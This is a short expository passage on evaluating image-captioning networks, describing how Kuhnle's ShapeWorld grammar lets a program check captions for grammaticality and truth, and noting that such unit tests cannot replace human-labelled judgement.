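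The best reply is to test the parts that do have a rule. Kuhnle describes a project that did this for image captions. Nobody can define a good caption, so the usual scores measure how closely a caption resembles ones that people wrote. But ShapeWorld's grammar can also turn a sentence back into its meaning, so a program could check whether a network's caption was grammatical and true of the picture. A third measure tracked how varied the captions were. The usual scores sometimes differed where these measures did not, and they failed to reflect large differences in how often the captions were true.

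A caption can still be true but useless, for example if it mentions a cloud but not the burning house beneath it. This last objection therefore still holds for much of what people call understanding or reasoning. Unit tests can show that a system lacks something those abilities require, but testers still need human-labelled examples to judge the rest, and people do not always agree on the labels.
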